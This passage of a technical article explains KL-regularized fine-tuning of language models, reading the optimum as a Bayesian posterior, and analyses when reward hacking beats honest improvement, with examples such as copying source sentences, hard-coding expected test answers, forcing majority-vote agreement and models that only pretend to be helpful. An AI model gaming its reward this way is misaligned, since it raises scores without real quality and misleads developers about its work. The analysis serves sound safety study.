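# KL-regularized fine-tuning: when divergence from the base model makes gaming cheaper or dearer than honest improvement

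## Fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the base model

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a language model to score well on some measure of quality while limiting how far its outputs drift from those of an earlier model, usually the one it started from. It does this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the drift, which is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Because scores are imperfect, a model can raise its score either by doing the task better or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the two models assign to outputs, so it can hold back either the exploit or the wanted improvement, depending on which the earlier model was less likely to produce.

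### Models, rewards and proxies

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. So for a fixed prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over complete outputs, and generating an answer means drawing a sample from it. Pretraining fits this distribution to a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that reshapes it for some purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate demonstrations. When these are good answers to users' requests, the result is an instruction-tuned model.

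Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Researchers call a model trained this way a policy.

The reward often comes from a second neural network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) trained a reward model to predict which of four outputs human labelers would pick as best. It used 5,000 of these comparisons to teach a style of writing and up to 60,000 to teach summarization. For mathematics and programming, an automatic test can supply the reward instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared final answers with known solutions and ran code on predefined test cases. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because policies had exploited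 them in large-scale training.

In either case, the score is only a proxy for what the developers want. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective". The proxy reward is the score training optimizes, and the true reward is the quality the score is meant to measure. Honest improvement raises the proxy reward by raising the true reward. Gaming, also called reward hacking, raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward.

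Real cases can mix gaming with honest improvement. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization policy ended up copying whole sentences from its source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, but they slightly preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the source. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. By the researchers' own count, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries contained only supported statements, against 6 of 30 on each task before training. Still, the policy's win over human writers was probably due in good part to the labelers' shortcut.

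### The objective

Maximizing the reward alone has a drawback even when the reward is perfect. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy would then produce nothing but the single highest-scoring output, or several if they tie. With an imperfect reward the favored output may also be nonsense. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without a penalty, its continuations of a story began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The usual remedy is to maximize

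J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

Here π is the policy, x is an output, and E[r(x)] is the average proxy reward over outputs drawn from π. The base model, π0, stays fixed, and KL(π‖π0) is the policy's KL divergence from it. The coefficient β sets how much reward the penalty subtracts per unit of divergence. J is defined for a single prompt, and training averages it over many prompts. The policy that maximizes J has a simple closed form, which uses the reward to reweight the base model's probabilities.

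The divergence itself is an average of logarithms:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) · ln(π(x) / π0(x)), summed over all outputs x

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. When fine-tuning makes an output e ≈ 2.72 times as probable, that output's log-probability rises by one nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model that summarizes articles has only three possible outputs. Before fine-tuning, it writes a vague summary 70% of the time, writes a careful one 25% of the time and copies sentences 5% of the time. Fine-tuning changes these shares to 20%, 30% and 50%.

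| Output | π0 | π | Improbability, −ln π0 | Log-ratio, ln(π/π0) | Contribution, π · ln(π/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague summary | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.357 | −1.253 | −0.251 |
| Careful summary | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.386 | 0.182 | 0.055 |
| Copied sentences | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.996 | 2.303 | 1.151 |

The last column adds up to 0.955 nats, with 1.151 from copying, 0.055 from careful summaries and −0.251 from vague summaries. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.0955 units of reward, so the change improves the training objective if it raises the average proxy reward by more than that. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a variance of 1 over the base model's outputs, so their coefficient of 0.1 for news summaries subtracted a tenth of a standard deviation of reward per nat.

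### What is expensive and what is cheap

KL divergence is not a true distance, partly because KL(π‖π0) and KL(π0‖π) generally differ. The objective uses KL(π‖π0), known as the reverse KL. It averages over the policy's outputs, so it is large when the policy often produces something that the base model almost never would. Behavior that the policy abandons affects it only indirectly, because the probability of that behavior shifts to other outputs.

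In the example, the base model copies one time in twenty and writes a careful summary a quarter of the time. A policy that always copies has a divergence of 2.996 nats. A policy that never writes careful summaries, and keeps the other two outputs in their old proportion, has a divergence of only 0.288 nats, about a tenth as much. The forward KL, KL(π0‖π), would be infinite in both cases, since it averages over the base model's outputs and each policy has dropped at least one of them. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL in training a small model on mathematics and found that the reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the outputs more varied than was useful.

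Three quantities in the table are easy to confuse. The improbability of an output, −ln π0(x), depends only on the base model and does not change during training. For copying it is 2.996 nats. The log-ratio, ln(π(x)/π0(x)), determines the penalty when the policy produces that output. For copying it is 2.303 nats, and it would reach 2.996 only if the policy copied every time. The log-ratio is negative for vague summaries, which therefore receive a small bonus, because the policy now writes fewer of them than the base model did. The divergence of the whole policy is the average of these log-ratios over the policy's outputs. It is 0.955 nats here and cannot be negative.

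The gap between improbability and log-ratio is far wider for real text. A hundred-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of about one in seven has an improbability of about 195 nats. Almost any answer of that length is similarly improbable, because there are so many ways to word it. A policy identical to the base model can write such an answer without penalty, because the log-ratio is zero. The penalty arises when training shifts probability toward an output or a whole class of outputs, such as "summaries that copy".

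Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so training uses samples. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted β times the log-ratio from the reward of each sampled summary. Over many samples, these penalties average out to β · KL(π‖π0). A text's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so implementations can apply the penalty at each token and add the reward-model score at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

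Some systems, including *DeepSeek-R1*, use another formula, π0/π − 1 − ln(π0/π), which is never negative. In the summarization example, it gives 1.247, 0.016 and 1.403 for the three outputs, where the log-ratios were −1.253, 0.182 and 2.303. The average is again 0.955. So a "KL" reported for a single output can be either of two quite different numbers, though both estimate the same divergence.

### Which model serves as the reference

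"Base model" here means π0, regardless of how it has already been trained. Many papers use the term only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining, and call π0 the reference model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that the base model and the reference model are often, but not necessarily, the same.

Developers differ in which reference model they measure divergence from. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had been trained further on novels. Stiennon and colleagues used a model that had already learned to summarize from human examples. According to Lambert, the reference is now most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with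 β = 0.001. The developers replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run.

The choice of reference matters because the penalty measures divergence from π0. Suppose that supervised fine-tuning had raised the copying rate in the example from 5% to 30%. A policy that always copies would then have a divergence of 1.204 nats from the fine-tuned model, compared with 2.996 from the pretrained model. The penalty ignores any change made before the reference was fixed. If the reference is replaced during training, the penalty also stops counting the drift before each replacement. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that measuring divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the first weakens the penalty.

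A reference model can also cause the penalty to fall too heavily on good behavior. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, studied references produced by distillation, which trains a compact model to imitate a larger one. The compact model tends to lose the larger model's rarer behaviors. In a toy problem and in a family of small language models, fine-tuning from the distilled reference reached lower reward than fine-tuning the undistilled model first and distilling afterwards. Part of their explanation is that the log-ratio of a desirable answer grows without limit as its probability under π0 approaches zero.

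That is true of a policy that already gives the answer at some steady rate. A policy that starts as a copy of π0 has an initial log-ratio of zero, and its first difficulty is that it hardly ever samples the answer, as Cha and Cho also describe. Neither mechanism requires the answer to be desirable, so a reference that almost never produces a particular exploit hinders gaming in the same two ways.

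### Where the penalty came from

The idea comes from control theory, where "KL control" means pursuing a reward while staying close to a prior way of acting. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to models that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy to serve as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of melody. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data and keep its output varied, because they did not trust hand-written rewards to capture everything that makes a good melody. The results depended on the size of the reward. A penalty of 100 points for excessive repetition cut the share of notes in repeated runs from 63% to almost none, while a bonus of 3 points for a melody with a single highest and lowest note had little effect.

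A second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, produced an early example of gaming. The researchers saw that a model could collect reward by writing repeated "N"s or a long row of carbon atoms, so they changed the reward to exclude both. The fine-tuned model still tended to write simple, carbon-heavy molecules. It wrote somewhat more valid molecules than before (36% against 30%), but its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to simple strings scoring well on the other measures and to carbon already being very likely under the original network. A penalty for diverging from the prior offers little protection against a shortcut that is already likely under it.

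*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) extended the method to dialogue. Its models still produced plausible language but shifted toward cheerful, polite remarks, presumably because these had drawn positive responses from people in the training data.

Ziegler and colleagues then applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target and let β adjust itself:

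β(next) = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the policy's KL divergence from the base model is above the target, β rises by up to 2% per update; if it is below, β falls. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, practitioners later returned to a small fixed β, and many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty.

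The stated purposes of the penalty have stayed fairly stable. One is to keep outputs fluent and varied. The algebra shows how a single term can do both, because

−KL(π‖π0) = H(π) + E[ln π0(x)]

where H(π), the entropy, measures how varied the policy's outputs are, and the second term is higher for text that the base model considers likely. Another purpose is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) gives the reason: reward models typically learn from human judgments of the reference model's own outputs, so their scores become less trustworthy on text of a kind that the reference rarely writes. This second purpose is the one that bears directly on gaming, and it carries over poorly to automatic tests. A test suite does not learn from the base model's outputs, and a flaw in it may lie anywhere.

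An accident during Ziegler and colleagues' experiments showed that fluency guarantees little about content. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the model toward natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote coherent, sexually explicit text in response to every prompt.

The strength of the penalty also needs tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, human ratings were best with a coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

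## The optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior

When β is zero, the objective is just the average reward, and moving probability from a lower-scoring output to a top-scoring one always raises it, however small the gap. Korbak and colleagues call the end point distribution collapse. Even a learner that had tried every possible text would end up writing only the best one, so poor exploration is not the cause. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent, which researchers have seen in translation, summarization, story writing and code generation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the average-reward objective itself and describes the KL penalty as a counteracting term that needs careful tuning.

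Collapse may not always be a fault. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that someone who wants a translation may want only the best one. But they argue that the spread of a model's outputs carries information about its uncertainty, and that methods that use the whole distribution often find better translations than the single most probable one.

### Rewriting the objective

A few lines of algebra show what the penalty puts in place of collapse. Writing out both parts of the objective as one sum gives

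J(π) = Σ π(x) · [r(x) − β · ln(π(x)/π0(x))]

Since r(x) = β · ln exp(r(x)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = β · Σ π(x) · ln(π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / π(x))

The product π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is the base model's probability, scaled up according to the reward. These products don't add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

π\*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

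Substituting Z · π\*(x) for the product leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, and its score is β · ln Z. The divergence in this formula is the policy's divergence from π\*, whereas the penalty in the original objective uses its divergence from the base model.

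For instance, suppose the vague, careful and copied summaries from the earlier example have proxy rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, and β = 0.1.

| Output | π0 | r | exp(r/β) | π0 · exp(r/β) | π\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague summary | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.197 |
| Careful summary | 0.25 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.847 | 0.520 |
| Copied sentences | 0.05 | 0.3 | 20.09 | 1.004 | 0.283 |

Here Z is 3.552 and the highest attainable score is 0.127. A policy that always copies gets the full reward of 0.3 but incurs a penalty of almost exactly 0.3, so its score is close to zero. The fine-tuned policy of the earlier example, with shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, scores 0.114. This is about 0.012 below the maximum, and the gap equals β times the policy's divergence from π\*, which is 0.123 nats.

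*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same optimum by differentiating J under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. This makes it easier to see than the algebra does that every output has the same net value at the optimum, where net value is reward minus penalty, r(x) − β · ln(π(x)/π0(x)). If one output had a higher net value than another, shifting a little probability toward it from the other would raise the score. In the example, all three net values equal 0.127.

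The derivation needs β above zero and a reward with an upper limit, so that Z is finite. If π0(x) is zero, π\*(x) is also zero, whatever the reward. Language models seldom give any token a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small.

### Reading it as Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its probability before the evidence (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). The formula for π\* has the same form, with possible texts as the hypotheses, the base model as the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) in the role of the likelihood.

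A likelihood is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but exp(r/β) does whenever r is positive. Korbak and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards are never positive. They then define a binary variable, "optimality", which is true of a text x with probability exp(r(x)) when β is 1. If r(x) is the log probability that x is inoffensive, the posterior is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Any reward with an upper limit can meet the assumption if we subtract its maximum. This leaves π\* unchanged, because subtracting a constant from every reward scales the numerator of π\* and Z by the same factor.

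Subtracting 0.3 in the summarization example turns the three factors into 0.05, 0.37 and 1. If an editor accepts vague drafts from the base model 5% of the time, careful ones 37% of the time and copied ones always, the editor accepts about 18% of all drafts. The accepted drafts have the same proportions as π\*: 20% vague, 52% careful and 28% copied.

A smaller coefficient β gives the evidence more weight. Halving β squares every factor, which is equivalent to observing a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength. At β = 1 the example's posterior is 65% vague, 28% careful and 6% copied, close to the base model. At β = 0.01 it is more than 99.9% copied. Distribution collapse is the limit in which the evidence is so strong that the prior affects only how probability is divided among outputs tied for the top score.

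### Variational inference

Nobody can compute π\* directly for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible output. Variational inference, a standard method for approximating such posteriors, replaces the sum with a search. It searches a family of distributions that are easy to work with for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. If the family contains every distribution, the search returns the posterior itself, and otherwise it returns the nearest member, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. In fine-tuning, the family is the set of distributions that some setting of the network's parameters can produce.

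The search is possible because it doesn't require knowing Z. Dividing the objective by β gives

J(π)/β = ln Z − KL(π‖π\*)

With rewards shifted so that none is positive, Z is the probability that the imaginary editor accepts a draft from the base model. Statisticians call this probability the evidence, and its logarithm is −1.733 in the example. Since KL divergence is never negative, J(π)/β can't exceed the log evidence, so it is called the evidence lower bound. For the policy with shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, the bound is −1.855. Training raises the bound but doesn't change the evidence, so each increase reduces the KL divergence between the policy and the posterior.

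*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that reward minus penalty is a sensible single number for comparing training methods, because it ranks policies by their closeness to π\*. This works only among policies with the same reward function, β and base model. Since Z is unknown, the comparison shows which policy is closer to π\* but not how far either is from it.

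### Pass/fail rewards

The posterior is simplest when the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. Let p be the base model's pass rate. Every passing output has its probability multiplied by the same factor, exp(1/β), and every failing output keeps its old weight, so Z = (1 − p) + p · exp(1/β). The pass rate of the optimal policy is

μ = p · exp(1/β) / ((1 − p) + p · exp(1/β))

As β approaches zero, μ approaches 1. The probability of failing outputs goes to zero and the probability of each passing output x approaches π0(x)/p, so the limit is the base model conditioned on passing. Its divergence from the base model is −ln p, or 2.303 nats for a base model that passes one time in ten. At every value of β, passing outputs have the same probabilities relative to one another as in the base model. If a twentieth of the base model's passing programs hard-code the expected answers, a twentieth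 of the optimal policy's passing programs do too.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this case to show what the penalty contributes. Without the penalty (β = 0), every distribution that always passes has the same average reward of 1, so a model that recites one memorized solution ties with a model that keeps the base model's full range of solutions. Among the distributions that always pass, the conditioned base model has the smallest divergence from the base model, so it scores higher than any given rival when β is positive and small enough.

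By the same formulas, the optimal policy's pass rate depends on the base model's pass rate as well as on β. For the optimal policy to pass 90% of the time, β must be 0.228 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.455 if it passes half the time. If the base model already passes 90% of the time, any finite β pushes the pass rate above 90%. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target pass rate, estimating the base model's pass rate from samples and computing β from the two.

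None of this guarantees that training will find the conditioned base model. One obstacle is that the conditioned model gives failing outputs zero probability, so the reverse KL to it is infinite for any policy that fails even once in a million tries. Standard training can therefore target only the posteriors for positive β, which approach the conditioned model but always have infinite reverse KL to it. The forward KL averages over the conditioned model's outputs, so it can be finite even when the policy sometimes fails.

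A more serious obstacle is that the network may be unable to represent the target. A language model can easily memorize one passing answer, but spreading probability over all the passing answers in the right proportions requires coordinated choices throughout the text. For some simple tests, researchers have proved that no standard token-by-token model can do this. When β is small, the objective then favors the representable policy that passes most often, which tends to be narrow.

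Dymetman demonstrated this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passed if its first and last tokens matched, which happened about 35% of the time under the base model. When choosing the last token, the policy had access to only the middle one. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The base model conditioned on passing would give nearly half its probability to the six other passing sequences. The pattern recurred with eight random base models.

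The experiment also shows that a more varied policy can pass less often. The policy closest to the conditioned model in forward KL passed only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. A more expressive network does not entirely prevent collapse. Even when the policy could look at both earlier tokens, and so could represent the target exactly, it still collapsed when trained from the base model with a small β, though starting from a solution for a moderate β helped considerably. Dymetman presents collapse in larger models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

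In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a model to approximate the base model's distribution with wrong answers removed, using a family of divergences that runs between forward and reverse KL. On a benchmark of theorem proving in the proof-checking language Lean, their method had the best coverage of those compared, meaning that it solved the largest share of problems at least once in many attempts.

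Collapse removes one reassuring feature of the posterior, which is that honest and dishonest passing outputs keep the base model's proportions. A policy that collapses may settle on either kind. In Dymetman's experiment, it settled on sequences that follow the simplest rule, copying the previous token. An exploit that amounts to a simple rule could have the same advantage over solutions that vary from problem to problem.

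### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it splits fine-tuning into modeling, which is choosing the distribution the finished model should have, and inference, which is sampling from that distribution or a close approximation. The target distribution needn't come from exponentiating a reward. For a chatbot that must never curse, a developer could set the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

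The inference task can be solved variationally, by training a network with reinforcement learning, or by sampling, which leaves the network unchanged. The imaginary editor uses sampling when discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a more efficient sampling method for agents that act over many steps and whose parameters are inaccessible. They run several copies of the agent in parallel, predict each copy's future reward with a small separate network, and periodically replace unpromising copies with duplicates of promising ones. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, this outperformed training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, once the method had enough computing power at test time. In the experiments they kept only the best run, which adds a selection step beyond sampling from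 π\*.

The division between modeling and inference helps locate a failure. If the reward favors a trick, π\* favors it too, and better inference brings the policy closer to the trick. If the reward is sound but the outputs are monotonous, the approximation is probably at fault. Gaming in the strict sense is a modeling failure, so a better optimizer won't reliably fix it.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without minimizing a divergence leads to degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it gets results comparable to KL-regularized reinforcement learning by minimizing the forward KL to a target distribution. They infer that the divergence accounts for the success of both methods. They also say that treating the penalty as just part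 of the reward, as is usual, doesn't explain why that particular reward should be chosen.

The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that reward maximization alone is insufficient and that reinforcement learning isn't the only way to reach a good target. The two descriptions have the same objective and optimum, but differ on whether closeness to the base model is part of the goal. Someone who wants a faithful model of human text, updated on some preference, will say it is. Someone who wants a capable decision-maker may see the penalty as a temporary aid, useful while the policy explores or while the reward model is accurate only for familiar text, and prefer to put any desired variety into the reward.

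Korbak and colleagues also list limitations of their account. It takes the reward model as given, although reward models contain exploitable errors and annotators often disagree. Pairs of annotators agreed 68% of the time in one project the paper cites and 72% in another, so it is unclear what a perfectly accurate reward would be. The account doesn't explain why the reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence during training, and it gives little help in choosing β.

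### Conditioning on approval

If fine-tuning conditions the base model on a high reward, the result depends on how likely the base model considers different sources of high-scoring text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor that infers from the text so far what kind of situation or author is likely to have produced it. On this view, training for helpfulness might yield a prediction of what a very helpful AI would write, or just as well a prediction of what an AI pretending to be helpful would write, since both fit the rewards.

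The formula for π\* makes the point precise. Suppose that the base model's outputs are a mixture, in which source h, such as a careful expert or a flatterer, has prior probability P(h). Summing π\* over each source's texts gives the source's new weight:

P\*(h) ∝ P(h) · E[exp(r(x)/β), averaged over texts from h]

The reward affects a source's weight only through the scores of its texts. Two sources whose texts score alike keep the relative weights they had in the base model, even if one is honest and the other isn't. With a pass/fail reward and β near zero, the reward multiplies each source's prior weight by a factor proportional to its pass rate. Conditioning on approval therefore favors any strategy that wins approval, and the balance between gaming and honest strategies depends on both their prior weights and their pass rates.

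Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show how a different prior changes the best explanation of the same evidence. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Their other example is a model trained with a reward for images that people find beautiful. The trained model might predict a more beautiful world, the tastes of one particular rater, or the work of a sycophant who wants that rater's approval.

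They suggest two precautions. A developer could ask people how probable it is that an output has some property and use the logarithm of their answer as the reward. At β = 1, exp(r) is then the stated probability, and the update is an ordinary Bayesian one to the extent that people's estimates are accurate. If that isn't possible, the developer could bound the reward, which limits how far any update can go. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities can change by a factor of at most exp(10), about 22,000. This does little to prevent exploits that are already common, but an exploit that starts out a billion times less likely than an honest answer would still be at least 45,000 times less likely under the optimal policy.

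Fine-tuned models may not actually behave like conditioned predictors. Hubinger and colleagues call the idea that they do the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis, and judge it "plausible, but uncertain". Training might repurpose the mechanisms a model uses to predict goal-directed people, so that the model uses them to pursue reward. A simple goal-seeking process might also be easier for the network to encode than a complicated condition on human text. Hubinger and colleagues count mode collapse, the loss of variety in fine-tuned models, as a sign that real training departs from the theory and may also do so in less visible ways.

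The formula gives the best distribution of answers for each training prompt separately, so it can't determine whether the model will resemble a helpful AI or a pretender on new prompts. The two might give the same answers to the training prompts and different answers elsewhere. Which one the model resembles on new prompts depends on how the network generalizes.

### How far the analogy holds

The likelihood in Bayes' rule normally comes from a model of how the world produces data. A reward instead comes from a labeler's preferences or a programmer's test, and nobody has observed the "optimality" of a text. According to *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026), a KL-regularized update is a Bayesian posterior in the full sense only if we assume that the signal behind it is a real variable in the same probability model as the outputs. Otherwise the update is only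 "posterior-like". Even under that assumption, the shift in probabilities determines rewards only up to a constant for each context.

Statisticians study such updates as generalized Bayesian inference, in which a loss replaces the likelihood and the update multiplies the prior by an exponential of the negative loss. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the resulting Gibbs posterior as the best trade-off between expected loss and KL divergence from the prior. The fine-tuning objective makes the same trade-off, with negative reward as the loss. But *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) argues that the definition alone doesn't make such a posterior meaningful, and that it can be trusted only if its conclusions turn out to be reliable.

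The objection doesn't change the algebra. The optimum is still π\*, and the ratio of two outputs' probabilities still changes by a factor of exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. But we can no longer presume that updating on evidence brings beliefs closer to the truth, because a flawed reward acts as false evidence, and a smaller β gives it more weight. The analogy is closest to literal for pass/fail tests, because "this program passed" is a real event, although a program can pass the test without solving the problem.

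In ordinary Bayesian inference, the model of the data determines the weight of the evidence. In fine-tuning, developers choose that weight by setting β. Generalized Bayes also requires a choice, because its learning rate, the counterpart of 1/β, sets how much the loss counts relative to the prior, as *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) explains. Different methods of choosing the learning rate give different answers. In one test in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), one method produced 95% intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. Another tended to make the learning rate too large, so its intervals contained the true value too rarely. The statisticians could check this because they knew the true value. The nearest equivalent in fine-tuning is to measure true reward at several values of β, as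 the InstructGPT developers did with human ratings. The Bayesian account therefore predicts how behavior should change as β changes, but it doesn't determine which β is right.

Finally, a trained network only approximates π\*. Practical algorithms optimize stand-ins for the objective, and Fan explicitly declines to claim that they reach the optimum. The identity J = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*) still holds for every policy, however badly trained, but its implications for behavior depend on β. Suppose a policy produces only a subset of outputs that has 1% of the probability under π\*, and keeps their relative proportions. Its divergence from π\* is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. At β = 0.001, the value used for R1-Zero, this lowers the objective by 0.0046, about as much as losing half a percentage point of accuracy on a pass/fail test. When β is this small, the posterior is a fair guide to which large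 reward differences will shape the trained policy, but not to how the policy divides its probability among outputs with equal reward.

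## The cost of a strategy, and when gaming beats honest improvement

The posterior assigns a probability to each text, but gaming and honest work each include many texts. For example, a program that hard-codes the expected answers can use any variable names, and correct programs vary just as much. A strategy here means any set of outputs, and a policy follows a strategy whenever its output is in that set.

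### What a strategy costs

Let S be a strategy and π0(S) the total probability that the base model gives to the outputs in it. A policy that always follows S puts all its probability inside the set. One such policy is the base model conditioned on S, which gives each output x in the set the probability π0(x|S) = π0(x)/π0(S). For any policy π that always follows S, the log-ratio of each output splits in two:

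ln(π(x)/π0(x)) = ln(π(x)/π0(x|S)) − ln π0(S)

The last term is the same for every output, so averaging over the policy's outputs gives

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖π0(·|S)) − ln π0(S)

KL divergence is never negative, so the policy's divergence from the base model is at least −ln π0(S), with equality only if π is the base model conditioned on S. The pass/fail result from Dymetman is the special case in which S is the set of outputs that pass.

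This minimum is the cost of the strategy. If the base model games the grader one time in 1,000, a policy that always does so diverges from it by at least 6.9 nats. Probabilities within a strategy add up, so an exploit with 1,000 equivalent wordings, each with a probability of one in a million, also has a cost of 6.9 nats. Always using one particular wording would raise the cost to 13.8 nats. For the same reason, the cost of exploiting the grader in any available way is never higher than that of the lowest-cost single exploit.

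A policy needn't follow a strategy every time. Write p for π0(S). The cheapest way to follow S a fraction f of the time is to multiply every probability inside the set by f/p and every probability outside it by (1 − f)/(1 − p). The divergence is then

f · ln(f/p) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))

Any other way of reaching f changes the proportions inside or outside the set, and this adds to the divergence. For an exploit with p = 0.001, the formula gives:

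| Share of outputs that use the exploit | Least divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the base model) | 0 |
| 1% | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.367 |
| 50% | 2.761 |
| 90% | 5.892 |
| 100% | 6.908 |

Increasing an exploit's frequency tenfold from the base rate adds almost no KL divergence. The slope of the formula at f is ln(f/(1 − f)) − ln(p/(1 − p)), the increase in the exploit's log-odds. It is zero at the base rate and grows without limit as f approaches 1. A KL penalty therefore does little to stop an exploit from becoming somewhat more common, but it always keeps the optimal policy from adopting any strategy completely.

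The formula also gives the highest gaming rate possible under a given limit on divergence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning with automatic tests, uses a simpler bound, which says that the probability of gaming can't differ from its value in the base model by more than √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, this bound allows a rise of ten percentage points, whereas the exact formula limits our exploit to a rate of about 1.2%. At 2 nats, the simpler bound allows any rate, while the exact limit is about 39%.

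Neither bound refers to honesty. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no KL penalty can guarantee less gaming without a loss of correct answers, unless developers have other information about which accepted outputs are correct, such as audits. Swapping the labels "correct" and "gamed" on the accepted outputs doesn't change the reward, the base model or the penalty, so training proceeds identically. An update that makes gaming rarer under the original labels therefore makes correct answers rarer under the swapped ones. The proof only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible labeling, so a penalty may still help on a particular task.

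In training without answer keys, a policy can sometimes game the reward while diverging little from the base model. Some methods sample several solutions to a problem and reward those whose final answer agrees with the majority. A policy can earn full reward by ending every solution with the same answer, whatever reasoning comes before it. If the base model already gives that answer 40% of the time, always giving it adds 0.92 nats of divergence, however long the solutions are. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) removes this shortcut by excluding the answer tokens from both the reward signal and the penalty. The policy could still force agreement by making its reasoning uniform, but the paper proves that the penalty for doing so grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning, provided that a fixed fraction of the tokens change systematically. The same proof would apply to an honest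 change of reasoning on that scale, so it doesn't establish that honest improvement incurs a smaller penalty.

### The odds of gaming to honest output

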